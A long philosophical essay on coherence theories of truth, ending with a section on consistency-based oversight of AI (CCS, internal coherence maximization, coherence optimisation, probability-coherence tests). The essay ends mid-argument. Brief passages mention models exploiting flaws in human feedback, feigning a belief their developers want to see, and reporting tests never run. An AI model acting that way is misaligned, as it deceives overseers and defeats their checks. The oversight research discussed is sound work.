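A coherentist about truth who cannot rank sources by their accuracy can still define truth as coherence with the most comprehensive coherent system. On this view, the story in which Stubbs was hanged fails because it covers too little. Whether this works depends on what "comprehensive" means. A comprehensive system might be one that contains a great many propositions, one that accounts for a great deal of experience, or one that people would reach if they carried inquiry as far as it could go.

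### Size

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coherentists have to measure comprehensiveness by size to avoid relying on correspondence, and two systems can be equally large. In fact, all maximally consistent sets in a given language are the same size, because each one settles every question in that language. This is true of the eight sets about Stubbs, and it would be true of sets in a language rich enough to describe the whole of history.

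Requiring comprehensiveness excludes a novel as written, since no novel describes everything in its world. But every consistent novel is part of some maximally consistent set, and that set is as large as a complete and accurate history in the same language.

A coherentist could also compare systems in different languages and prefer the one that answers more questions. But a novelist who invents and names forty species of goblin can answer questions about them that no historian has asked.

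### Bradley's single demand

In *Essays on Truth and Reality*, Bradley (1914) describes perfect truth as an expression of the universe in ideas that does not conflict with itself and leaves nothing outside it. Comprehensiveness in this sense is not a matter of how many propositions a system contains. In the chapter "Coherence and Contradiction", he asks whether coherence and comprehensiveness are separate requirements or two aspects of one. If they are aspects of one requirement, a rival system that leaves something out is not fully coherent, and a coherentist can reject it without adding a second requirement.

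Followers of Hegel answered that anything less than the whole visibly contradicts itself, so anyone who thinks about it has to include its opposite in something wider. Bradley admired how much this method could do, but he could not find such a contradiction in every partial object. He gave two arguments of his own.

The first starts from experience. Whatever a person is thinking about, he also has a background of feeling that he is not attending to. A chess player studying the board may be cold and half aware of the rain. Because a person experiences more than the object of his thought, that object can seem incomplete to him even when it contains no contradiction. He may then look for what is missing.

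Bradley's other argument concerns judgement. He thought that every judgement ascribes something to reality as a whole. Someone might judge that reality is *a* and later that it is *b*, where *a* and *b* are different. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If there is no difference between reality and *a*, the first judgement identifies reality with *a* and the second identifies it with *b*. Together they identify *a* with *b*, which is a contradiction.
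2. If there is a difference, reality is *a* only under some condition, and the judgement is incomplete until it states that condition.
3. The condition also belongs to reality, so a judgement that includes it needs further conditions, and so on until it includes everything.

Stout offered "it is possible to produce sparks by striking flint" as an unconditional truth. Bradley replied that the opposite is also true, because whether striking flint can produce sparks depends on conditions that the sentence does not state. Someone who adds that the flint is dry and struck with steel comes closer to the truth, but can always add more. Bradley concluded that people avoid contradiction by taking in more of reality, and that coherence and comprehensiveness are therefore united in principle, though they may diverge in practice.

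This argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already share Bradley's view of judgement, and he said he was not addressing such people. A person who calls a flint grey ascribes a colour to it without identifying it with greyness, so he can add that it is hard without identifying grey with hard. Bradley expected this objection and answered that the "and" in "grey and hard" depends on a whole in which the two qualities are already together. Perhaps it does, but the flint itself seems to be a large enough whole, so it does not follow that "the flint is grey" contradicts itself by leaving out the rest of the universe.

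### What a novel leaves out

Even if Bradley's two demands are separate, his kind of comprehensiveness deals with novels better than size does. A woman might read a novel in which Stubbs is hanged. The novel leaves out her chair, the noise of the street and the biography of Stubbs on her shelf. If she believed only the novel, she would be ignoring nearly everything she experiences. Once she includes this experience, the hanging conflicts with the biography, and she can fit everything together best by treating the hanging as the novelist's invention. Bradley held that even errors and fancies belong to the real world as facts in someone's mental history. A comprehensive system can therefore include the novel as a work of fiction.

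The woman's experience excludes the hanging here, and her experience is not a proposition. Bradley himself insisted that a judgement never contains the feeling it expresses. If a true system has to agree with what people feel and perceive, truth no longer depends only on how propositions fit together. Replacing her experience with descriptions of it would not help, because a rival system can include invented descriptions.

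Bradley could accept this because he was an idealist. He called it "an enormous assumption" that what satisfies us is real, and thought it tolerable only if the universe is one with each of us and knows itself in us. Without that belief, he thought, the assumption was like a lunatic's dream. He also didn't think human agreement could replace the belief, since humble creatures also gain confidence from working together, until a gardener's spade or a careless footstep proves them wrong.

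### Agreement at the end of inquiry

The American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce thought that investigators could start from the most opposed views and still reach the same conclusion. *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright 2000) quotes his statement that by the truth we mean the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed by all who investigate". If he was right, rival systems are only temporary.

But Peirce also wrote that the progress of inquiry carries people to this conclusion "by a force outside themselves". Two communities that only made their own beliefs coherent might never agree. If the outside force is the world acting on the investigators, they will agree that Stubbs died naturally because he did die naturally. Their agreement is then a result of the truth and cannot also be what the truth consists in.

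Philosophers now use "Peircean" for the theory that a proposition is true if and only if investigators would believe it after taking inquiry to an ideal limit. The theory does not predict that inquiry will ever reach that limit. Wright doubts that Peirce clearly held this view, although Peirce's later remark about what "sufficient inquiry" would lead to comes close.

Hilary Putnam defended a similar view in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), where he called truth "an idealization of rational acceptability". On this view, a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions, which nobody can fully attain, just as no surface is perfectly frictionless. Putnam wanted truth to be independent of what people can justify here and now, but not of all possible justification. He also expected truth to be stable, so that people under ideal conditions would come to agree.

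The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies this as a coherence theory whose specified set is what people like us would believe at some limit of inquiry. In 1990 Putnam complained that he had never meant a single set of conditions ideal for every question. Someone with normal eyesight and a clear head can judge whether there is a chair in Putnam's study by going in and looking in good light. Other statements need other conditions, and verifying one statement can make it impossible to verify another.

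Wright is not convinced by that last reason. It counts against a single limit of inquiry only if both statements must be true or false, and someone who ties truth to possible knowledge need not assume this. But Putnam's clarification does move his view away from coherence theories. If every statement has its own good conditions, truths need not all cohere with one system, and looking at a chair is not the same as fitting a belief about it into a system.

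### Plantinga's argument against ideal believers

The statement "inquiry is incomplete" is a problem for the Peircean theory. It is true now, but if investigators had reached the ideal limit, they would not believe it. The theory therefore implies that it is not true now.

Plantinga (1982), in *How to Be an Anti-Realist*, gave a formal argument of this kind, which Wright generalised to cover coherence theories as well. Let Q be the statement that someone has a comprehensive, maximally coherent set of beliefs. According to the theory, it is necessary that a statement is true if and only if it would cohere with such a set if Q were the case. The argument then goes as follows:

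1. The theory covers every statement, so it covers Q. Q is true if and only if Q would cohere with the set if Q were the case.
2. Suppose Q could be the case without cohering with the set. Q would then be true, but it would not meet the theory's condition for truth. The theory therefore rules this out.
3. So, necessarily, if Q is the case, Q coheres with the set.
4. It follows that if Q were the case, Q would cohere with the set.
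5. By step 1, Q is true.

Philosophers who define truth as what *would* cohere with an ideal set of beliefs use the conditional because they think nobody has such a set. Given the argument, they must conclude that somebody already has one.

Plantinga then added the principle that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary, and derived that ideal conditions for belief obtain necessarily. These conditions include a believer, and no human being exists necessarily, so he concluded that the sensible way to make truth depend on belief is to be a theist. God's beliefs would give a coherentist a single system with no gaps. But an omniscient being is one who knows everything that is true, so defining truth in terms of omniscience is circular.

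In *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, Brogaard and Salerno (2005) point out that Plantinga's argument assumes a single set of conditions that is ideal for judging every statement. Putnam thought that each statement has its own ideal conditions, and the argument does not apply directly to that view. For example, the ideal conditions for judging whether there is a chair in the study may differ from the ideal conditions for judging whether those conditions obtain.

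Wright thinks this only postpones the problem, because the argument works again if some statement describes the ideal conditions for judging itself. Brogaard and Salerno add that the argument needs only a statement whose truth is guaranteed by the ideal conditions for judging it. "Someone is thinking clearly" seems to be an example. Anyone well placed to judge it must be thinking clearly, and so would believe it. On Putnam's account, it would then be true in all circumstances, even in a universe with no minds.

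Brogaard and Salerno do not think this commits Putnam to theism. They diagnose a "conditional fallacy", a common fault in definitions that appeal to what would happen under some condition. Bringing about the condition can change the fact that the definition is about. For example, completing inquiry would make "inquiry is incomplete" false. They conclude that definitions of truth by what ideal believers would believe cannot avoid every form of this fallacy without a radical change in logic.

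A more modest proposal is that every truth would be believed under ideal conditions, without the converse claim that everything believed under those conditions is true. This blocks the argument at step 5. Wright objects that an ideal theory could then be false, which Putnam had wanted to deny.

### Superassertibility

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Wright had suggested an alternative, superassertibility, that does not mention an end of inquiry. A statement is superassertible if people could obtain evidence that justifies it, and if it would stay justified however closely they examined that evidence and however much they added to it. "Stubbs died in 1901" is superassertible if records of his death justify it and nothing anyone could discover would undermine it. Superassertibility does not require imagining a person who has discovered everything, so it is less exposed to Plantinga's argument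 than the Peircean theory is.

Superassertibility also partly protects against rival systems. Suppose one body of evidence permanently justifies "Stubbs was hanged" and another permanently justifies "Stubbs was not hanged". If people could combine the two bodies of evidence, the result would have to justify both statements, which no sensible standard of justification allows. So two contradictory statements can both be superassertible only if people cannot combine the evidence for them.

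This reasoning assumes that everyone uses the same standards of justification. The two communities that disagree about the age of the Earth may use different ones, so each could collect evidence forever and still find its own answer justified. To define truth as superassertibility, one has to say which standards count, and choosing the ones most likely to lead to the truth would again make the definition circular.

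### Facts that nobody will recover

In 1893 a Massachusetts jury acquitted Lizzie Borden of killing her father and stepmother with an axe. People still disagree about whether she did it, and perhaps nobody will ever find out. A history in which she is guilty and one in which she is innocent could then both fit everything that anyone will ever discover. Further investigation might not help, because evidence of the 1892 killings disappears over time. If truth is what investigators would settle on, neither history is true about whether she did it.

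In 1994, after he had given up his earlier theory, Putnam used the example of the sentence "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe". He said that if the sentence is true, it is true simply because she killed them. Truth can be beyond our power to recognise because some killers are, and Putnam saw nothing mysterious in that.

Wright thinks a philosopher can accept all this and still maintain some connection between truth and evidence. People occupy limited regions of space and time, so luck can determine whether evidence of an event reaches them. Someone in the right part of the house that morning would have known who the killer was. But what this witness would have seen depends on who killed the Bordens, as with the ball in the sealed box.

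### Can two complete theories fit every observation?

A witness could have decided between the two histories of the Borden case, but Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, considered rival theories that no observation could decide between. Two theories are empirically equivalent, roughly, if they have the same consequences for everything people could observe. If such theories can also contradict each other, a coherentist who requires a system to cover all possible experience could still be left with more than one system.

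Some examples of alternative systems are trivial. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, quotes Quine's suggestion of exchanging the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a scientific theory. The new theory makes the same predictions as the old one but contradicts it, because it includes sentences about "electrons" that are false according to the old one. Quine shared the ordinary view that these are two wordings of one theory.

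Quine also set aside rivals that come from adding an idle claim to a theory. For example, Newton's laws predict the same observations whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant velocity. Adding each claim to the laws gives two theories that contradict each other, though both are consistent with the laws. A coherentist can reply that neither addition is true, which is sensible because physicists no longer believe in absolute rest.

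Quine left open whether our theory of the world must have a rival that contradicts it, fits the same possible observations and cannot be turned into it by any reinterpretation of words. Johannesson proves that a consistent theory has such a rival if it postulates infinitely many unobservable things, uses standard first-order logic and has axioms that a mechanical procedure can recognise. He also assumes that we can divide the theory's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms. Philosophers disagree about when theories are empirically equivalent and when they are merely different wordings of the same theory, but the result holds on all the definitions he considers.

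This is a problem for a definition of truth as coherence with whatever system covers all possible observations, because possible rivals are enough to refute a definition. It is much less worrying for scientists, because Johannesson proves that a rival exists without showing that it is as simple as the original or explains as much. Scientists would probably find many such rivals absurdly contrived.

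A coherentist could therefore also require the system to be simple, but would then need to say what simplicity has to do with truth. He could instead deny that either theory is true where the two conflict about unobservable things. That is easy to accept for absolute rest, but harder for electrons, if physicists can explain so much only by supposing that electrons exist.

### Theories that broaden and deepen

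A more practical question for scientists is whether a theory that covers more and more evidence is likely to be true. In *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, Thagard begins with some discouraging history. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. They extended the theory to phenomena as different as rusting and breathing, but phlogiston does not exist.

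The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell claimed that no theory that explained new kinds of facts had ever turned out to be false. The phlogiston theory was already a counterexample when he wrote. Other theories have since replaced his favourite examples, Newton's theory of gravity and the wave theory of light.

Thagard calls the explanation of new facts "broadening" and adds a second requirement, "deepening". A theory deepens when scientists discover an underlying mechanism that explains why it works. The germ theory of disease broadened as doctors traced more diseases to microbes. It deepened when biologists learned how viruses enter cells, copy themselves and disrupt the cells' functions. Nobody found a mechanism that explained how phlogiston worked. Thagard proposes that a theory is probably at least approximately true if it is the most coherent explanation of the evidence and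 has both broadened and deepened.

The word "approximately" allows for theories that were deepened even though they were partly false. Physicists explained how atoms behave by discovering their parts, although atoms were originally defined as having none. Newton's theory of gravity is also strictly false, but Einstein arguably deepened it by explaining gravity through the curvature of space-time. Thagard answers that most of what atomic theory claimed about matter has survived and that Newton's predictions are very accurate at low speeds and for small masses. He argues that deepened theories succeed because the world really is organised in layers, with organisms made of cells, cells of molecules and molecules of atoms.

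Thagard's proposal is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. Many of his best examples depend on molecular biology and modern physics. He warns against trusting recent theories just because nobody has overturned them, since better ones may not have had time to appear. The same warning applies to recently deepened theories. His proposal also does not answer Quine's question, because an empirically equivalent rival would fit each new observation equally well. Perhaps someone could also devise a rival account of the underlying mechanisms.

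Thagard is still not persuaded that truth is coherence. Scientific evidence suggests that the universe is more than ten billion years old, whereas people have been constructing representations of it for less than a million. He argues that if the world existed for all that time with nobody to represent it, people should aim for representations that describe that world and don't merely agree with one another. He accepts that this does not refute the coherence theory, but thinks it shows that the theory gives minds an implausibly large role.

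The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a coherentist can reply by denying that propositions represent a mind-independent world. On this view, to assert something is to say that a system of beliefs supports it. This is consistent, but it is a strange account of assertion, because an astronomer who says that a star formed eight billion years ago seems to be talking about the star rather than about a system of beliefs.

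### Coherence in ethics, mathematics and counterfactuals

Thagard's objection is weaker for subjects that may have no independent facts to describe. Some philosophers therefore defend what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls partial coherentism, the view that truth consists in coherence only for some kinds of proposition. Wright finds the idea attractive for ethics, mathematics and counterfactual conditionals (statements about what would have happened if things had been different).

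Quine gave a well-known pair of counterfactuals about the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. In one, if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian. In the other, Verdi would have been French. Each fits well with everything we know, and it is hard to think of any fact that would decide between them. Here a coherentist can say that neither is true, or that each is true relative to certain assumptions, without denying anything obvious. But other counterfactuals, such as "If you had opened the box, you would have seen a red ball", plainly depend on facts.

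The usual axioms of set theory do not settle the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Some mathematicians are content to say that it holds in some universes of sets and not in others.

Tolerance is much harder to defend in arithmetic. If the usual axioms are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency, so someone could add the statement that they are inconsistent without producing a contradiction. The enlarged system would imply that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the usual axioms, but nobody checking the numbers one by one would ever find such a number. Most mathematicians would call the enlarged system wrong even though it is consistent.

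A coherentist about mathematics can exclude it by requiring more than consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a resemblance between coherentism and intuitionism, which ties the truth of a mathematical statement to a mental construction that proves it. An intuitionist would not accept that the number exists until someone showed how to construct it. But whether a construction succeeds does not seem to depend on which other statements mathematicians believe.

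John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium gives some support to the coherence theory that Quine and Dorsey favoured in ethics. In this method, people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two are consistent. But Rawls was describing how to justify moral judgements, and people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria. A coherentist must also claim that nothing beyond such an equilibrium could make a moral judgement true. People who think a society's moral views can be coherent and still wrong about slavery will reject that claim.

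Partial coherentists also have to explain arguments that combine different subjects. For example, "cruelty is wrong" and "this punishment was cruel" together entail that this punishment was wrong. On their view, the first premise may be true because it coheres with a moral system, and the second because of what happened to a prisoner. An argument is usually considered valid if its conclusion must be true when its premises are, so the philosopher Christine Tappolet asked in 1997 which kind of truth a mixed argument like this preserves. Partial coherentists can answer that all true statements share a general property of being true, but have it for different reasons in different subjects. But that general property cannot be coherence, since the second premise has it because of what happened to the prisoner.

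## What consistency-based oversight of AI would need

Developers usually train a language model, a program that generates text, in two stages. The model first learns to predict a huge amount of existing text, and the result is called a pretrained model. It then learns from people, who show it good answers or choose between pairs of its answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that the second stage becomes unreliable when tasks are too hard for people to judge, because the model can learn to copy people's mistakes or exploit flaws in their feedback.

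An overseer who cannot check a model's answers directly can still check whether they agree with one another. For example, someone who can't follow a long proof can notice that the model has labeled both the proof and a refutation of it correct. Consistency-based oversight means judging or training an AI system by this agreement, without comparing its answers with known correct ones.

Consistency-based oversight uses coherence only as a test of truth, so an overseer can prefer one source to another for its accuracy without arguing in a circle. But Russell's problem remains in practice, because many sets of answers are each coherent but incompatible with one another. Every method needs a way to single out one of them.

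### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They thought a model might write something false even when its internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing a text) distinguished true statements from false ones. The method looks for that distinction without using any correct answers.

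The method turns each question into two statements. For "Are cats mammals?", one statement answers yes and the other answers no. A small classifier takes the model's internal numbers for each statement and gives a probability that the statement is true. If p and q are the probabilities for "yes" and "no", the researchers adjust the classifier to make this sum as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

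(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A classifier could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

If the classifier gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", the sum of the two penalties is 0.01, and it is still 0.01 if those probabilities are swapped. Whenever the two probabilities add up to 1, exchanging true and false leaves the sum of the penalties unchanged. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this sum does not determine which side means "yes", and in their tests they used whichever reading was more accurate. Thagard's account of coherence has the same kind of symmetry.

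Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could in principle distinguish the correct labels from their mirror image, in which true and false are swapped. This is plausible because "and" does not treat true and false alike. A true statement joined to a false one makes a false conjunction. If all the labels were swapped, that conjunction would be labeled true even though one of its parts was labeled false, which is inconsistent. Some other rival sets of labels could still pass this test.

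Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. A classifier trained on correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. In another test, wrongly answered questions preceded the real ones. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy did not fall, so the method had found something other than what the model was about to write.

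What the method finds need not be knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". The next most prominent difference may not be truth. Suppose every text also mentions what a man called Edwin thinks. If Edwin is consistent, he agrees with exactly one of "yes" and "no", so a classifier that tracked his opinions would satisfy both terms of the sum perfectly.

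### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues work with the model's answers instead of its internal numbers. Suppose an overseer has a thousand proposed solutions to school mathematics problems and wants to label each one true or false. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies)

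To measure mutual predictability, the method hides one label, shows the pretrained model the other solutions with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The constant α sets the weight of predictability relative to consistency.

With four solutions and α set to 1, the mutual predictability is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42, if the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 in light of the other three. If the model gives each label only 0.6, the score falls to about −2.04. Labels that follow one clear pattern are easier to predict from one another, so they score higher.

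Calling everything true is also a clear pattern, so each label might get a probability of 0.95, for a total score of about −0.21. The consistency rules are meant to prevent this. One rule is that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true. If two of the four solutions break this rule when all are called true, the score drops by at least one point, to −1.21 or lower. For comparisons, the rule is that if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A.

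A thousand solutions can be labelled in too many ways to try them all. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks a solution, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck with early mistakes, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but it does this less often as the search continues. Like the fast methods for Thagard's problem, this search is not guaranteed to find the best set of labels.

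Models trained on these labels were as accurate as models trained on the correct ones on school mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions. They did better than models trained on crowdsourced human labels at judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they repeated the work after removing the correct labels from the data file, and one of them replicated the findings with different code and another model.

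They also tried the method on a task people do poorly, judging which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time, while the method reached 80 per cent, as good as using the correct labels. Finally, they used the method in training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with professional human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming.

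These results are impressive, but the consistency rules cannot account for them. The rule for comparisons would still hold if someone reversed every preference between chatbot replies. The reversed labels can score lower only if the pretrained model predicts them less well, given what it has learned about words such as "helpful". Wen and colleagues do not put the point in terms of rival systems, but one of their experiments illustrates it. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used the method to pick the better poem in each pair. It did no better than chance. The imagined person's preferences are consistent, but nothing the model had learned connected them with good poetry.

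Wen and colleagues designed this task to be impossible, and they describe the method as eliciting concepts already salient to the model. An overseer who cannot check the answers also can't easily tell whether the search has found her concept or another one. The researchers could tell in the labelling experiments because they had reference labels.

### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work. They consider a complete set of answers, with one answer to each question, and define its coherence as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to all the answers together:

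coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

Their example concerns which sauce to use on burgers and which to use on fries. A model might give the possible pairs of answers these probabilities:

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

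Mayonnaise is the least probable answer to each question taken separately, at 0.3 against 0.35 for either alternative. But mayonnaise for both is the most probable pair, so it is the most coherent. Unlike Shogenji's measure, this definition cannot rank a less probable story above a more probable one, if "probable" means probable according to the model.

To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly choose a question and draw a new answer to it given the current answers to all the others. They show that this procedure includes, as a special case, a kind of debate in which copies of a model argue for and against a claim and revise their arguments in reply. Internal coherence maximization is similar, but it predicts each answer from all the others, whereas the formula above uses only the earlier ones.

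Their main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns a learner who has N questions with correct answers. The learner chooses a complete set of answers by balancing accuracy on those N questions against a penalty for sets that are improbable under some distribution P, such as a pretrained model. With probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ average accuracy of Q − √(2L/N) + √((2 + o(1))/(N × L)) × (H(Q) − KL(Q‖P)).

Here L is log₂(1/δ), Q is any distribution over complete sets of answers, H(Q) measures how spread out Q is, and o(1) is a quantity that becomes negligible. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly P approximates Q. For example, suppose the source of correct answers always gives the answer that Bishop Stubbs died naturally. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9, the divergence is log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15. The divergence is about 3.3 if the probability is 0.1, and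 infinite if it is zero.

If we let Q be the source of the correct answers, the guarantee is strongest when P approximates Q as closely as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available in practice, because it has learned from the largest sample.

Qiu and colleagues stress that the theorem maximises only a lower bound for the worst case, and that they have not compared their penalty with others in practice. The theorem also requires L to be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers. If that number is 1,000, L might have to be 10,000, and the bound is then uninformative unless the learner has more than 20,000 correct answers. An overseer who turns to consistency may have no correct answers for the questions that matter. For methods that optimise coherence alone, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretrained model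 already contains the needed information about correct answers. They give an informal argument for this but do not claim a proof.

### When the training text is wrong or silent

In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues ask whether their procedure might settle on answers that are coherent but false, as a conspiracy theory can be. They reply that the search does not take place "in a vacuum". The model was pretrained on a vast amount of factual text, so most false systems contradict what it has learned and receive low scores.

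This resembles Hempel and Young's reply, which specified a set of propositions that people believe, except that the pretrained model takes the place of that set. Qiu and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it shows two advantages of their version. They are proposing a test, so they can say without circularity that people's writings are often accurate. And a model gives degrees of probability, so they can use it to weigh conflicting texts against one another, whereas Young had to look for the largest consistent set.

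The sauce example shows how the method can correct errors in the text. Suppose mayonnaise is the right answer to both questions. Mustard is then wrong, but more probable than the right answer when we consider burgers alone. The wrong answers are not concentrated on any single pair, however, so the method selects the right pair.

Systematic errors have the opposite effect. Suppose most texts repeat the story that Stubbs was hanged and buried in a prison yard, while a minority correctly report that he died naturally and was buried in a churchyard. A model might give the first pair of answers a probability of 0.6, the second 0.3 and each mixed pair 0.05. The most coherent pair is then the false one. Further questions about his trial would not help if those answers came from the same texts.

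The theorem does not protect against this. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the source of the data, and they treat a pretrained model as having learned from a sample of that source. The model learned from what people wrote. Where people wrote falsehoods, a model that matches their writing more closely is further from the truth, and maximising coherence under it moves the answers closer to the common mistake. The theorem would still be correct, because it guarantees only agreement with the source.

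Qiu and colleagues come close to conceding this. They say that the correct answers must be more coherent, according to the model, than an average set of answers drawn from it. If this condition fails, their guarantee is empty and the search may converge on a coherent falsehood. They also say that people usually discover an ideology is false when new observations conflict with it. That seems right about many errors, but new observations come from outside the texts the model was trained on.

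Sometimes the training text doesn't contain the answer to a question, such as how many sentences Jane Austen wrote on a particular day. The search still returns an answer unless someone has included "unknown" among the options. Qiu and colleagues note that if the questions are unrelated to the examples the model learned from, the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large.

The search can also drift, making answers more alike in a way that nobody would want. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had lost a job, and ran 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they lightly cherry-picked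 this case, and they measured style, not correctness.

Drift affected accuracy in a test on school mathematics. A small model answered 24.9 per cent of questions correctly at the start and 35.6 per cent after forty rounds, but the best round of each run, on average about the twentieth, reached 45.9 per cent. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, but note that this assumes someone can measure accuracy along the way. An overseer who can't check any answers would not know when to stop.

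### What disagreement reveals

Consistency is more dependable as a way of finding errors. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models obeyed the law of total probability. In one item, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. One source, a gazette, is either careful or careless. The probability of closure should then satisfy

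P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless).

The correct figures are 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. He then measured the gap, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the one he calculated from the parts. A gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50 per cent.

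GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, at 0.37. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with gaps above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of answers with gaps of 0.1 or less.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from incoherence that persists when a question is rephrased. He found persistent incoherence in four models, though it was small in GPT-6.1 Sol. But he measured the link between incoherence and error using a single wording, which mixes the two kinds of incoherence. His results therefore show that incoherence is a warning sign of error, but not how much of the link is due to persistent incoherence.

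If the direct answer and the calculated one differ, they can't both be right, and the gap between them can be no larger than the sum of their errors. But a small gap doesn't guarantee small errors, because both answers can be wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that the plant will close. It also gives a probability of 0.5 that the gazette is careful, and probabilities of closure of 0.9 if the gazette is careful and 0.7 if it is careless. The calculation gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, so the gap is zero, though the correct answer is 0.307.

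Such errors occur in practice. Answers with gaps of 0.1 or less were still wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, depending on the model, which is roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50 per cent. Some of this error reflects how models turn words such as "usually" into numbers. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's average error was 0.41 and Gemini's was 0.73, so ranking the two by coherence would have missed the difference in accuracy.

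A gap also does not show which answer to give up. Where the gaps were large, the calculated answer was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of cases for Gemini but in only 28 per cent for Haiku. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) found an even sharper contrast between two systems that sort requests into categories, Jev and Laya. It compared asking for a specific category directly with calculating the answer from broader categories. On one set of requests, the calculation lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Making either system coherent by always trusting the same kind of answer could therefore make it much more or much less accurate.

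### Whose beliefs?

An overseer has to know whether conflicting answers come from one believer before drawing conclusions from the conflict, because two people can contradict each other without either being incoherent. Smolin and Wilder (2026) investigated this question for language models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treating a belief as whatever best predicts a model's answers.

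Researchers gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf. For each case, they asked for sixteen responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

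The degree of belief differed between instances, meaning runs of the same model given different text. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Evidence from one instance still helped predict another, but usually less well than evidence from the instance being predicted.

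This affects what a consistency check can show, though Smolin and Wilder do not discuss oversight by consistency. If all the answers follow the same piece of reasoning, they may agree only because the model stuck to what it wrote earlier. If they come from separate instances, as in Potash's test, agreement is more informative, but some answers may differ because the instances reasoned differently, not because any of them contradicted itself.

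A predictable belief can also be false. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, Smolin and Wilder do not assume that the beliefs they infer are mostly true, so they could find that a model firmly and consistently suspects the wrong player. A capable model might also answer all sixteen questions as if it held a belief that its developers wanted to see, and the inferred number would then describe the pretended belief.

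### Input the system does not control

None of these papers sets out general conditions under which agreement among a system's answers would justify trusting those answers. The replies to Russell suggest four conditions, and the experiments help show how an overseer might meet them.

First, some of the input must come from outside the system. Haack's criticism of BonJour's Observation Requirement also applies to a model that reports having tested its own program, because the report does not guarantee that the model ran any test. In internal coherence maximization, the overseer chooses the questions but the model supplies every label, so the search adds no new information about the world.

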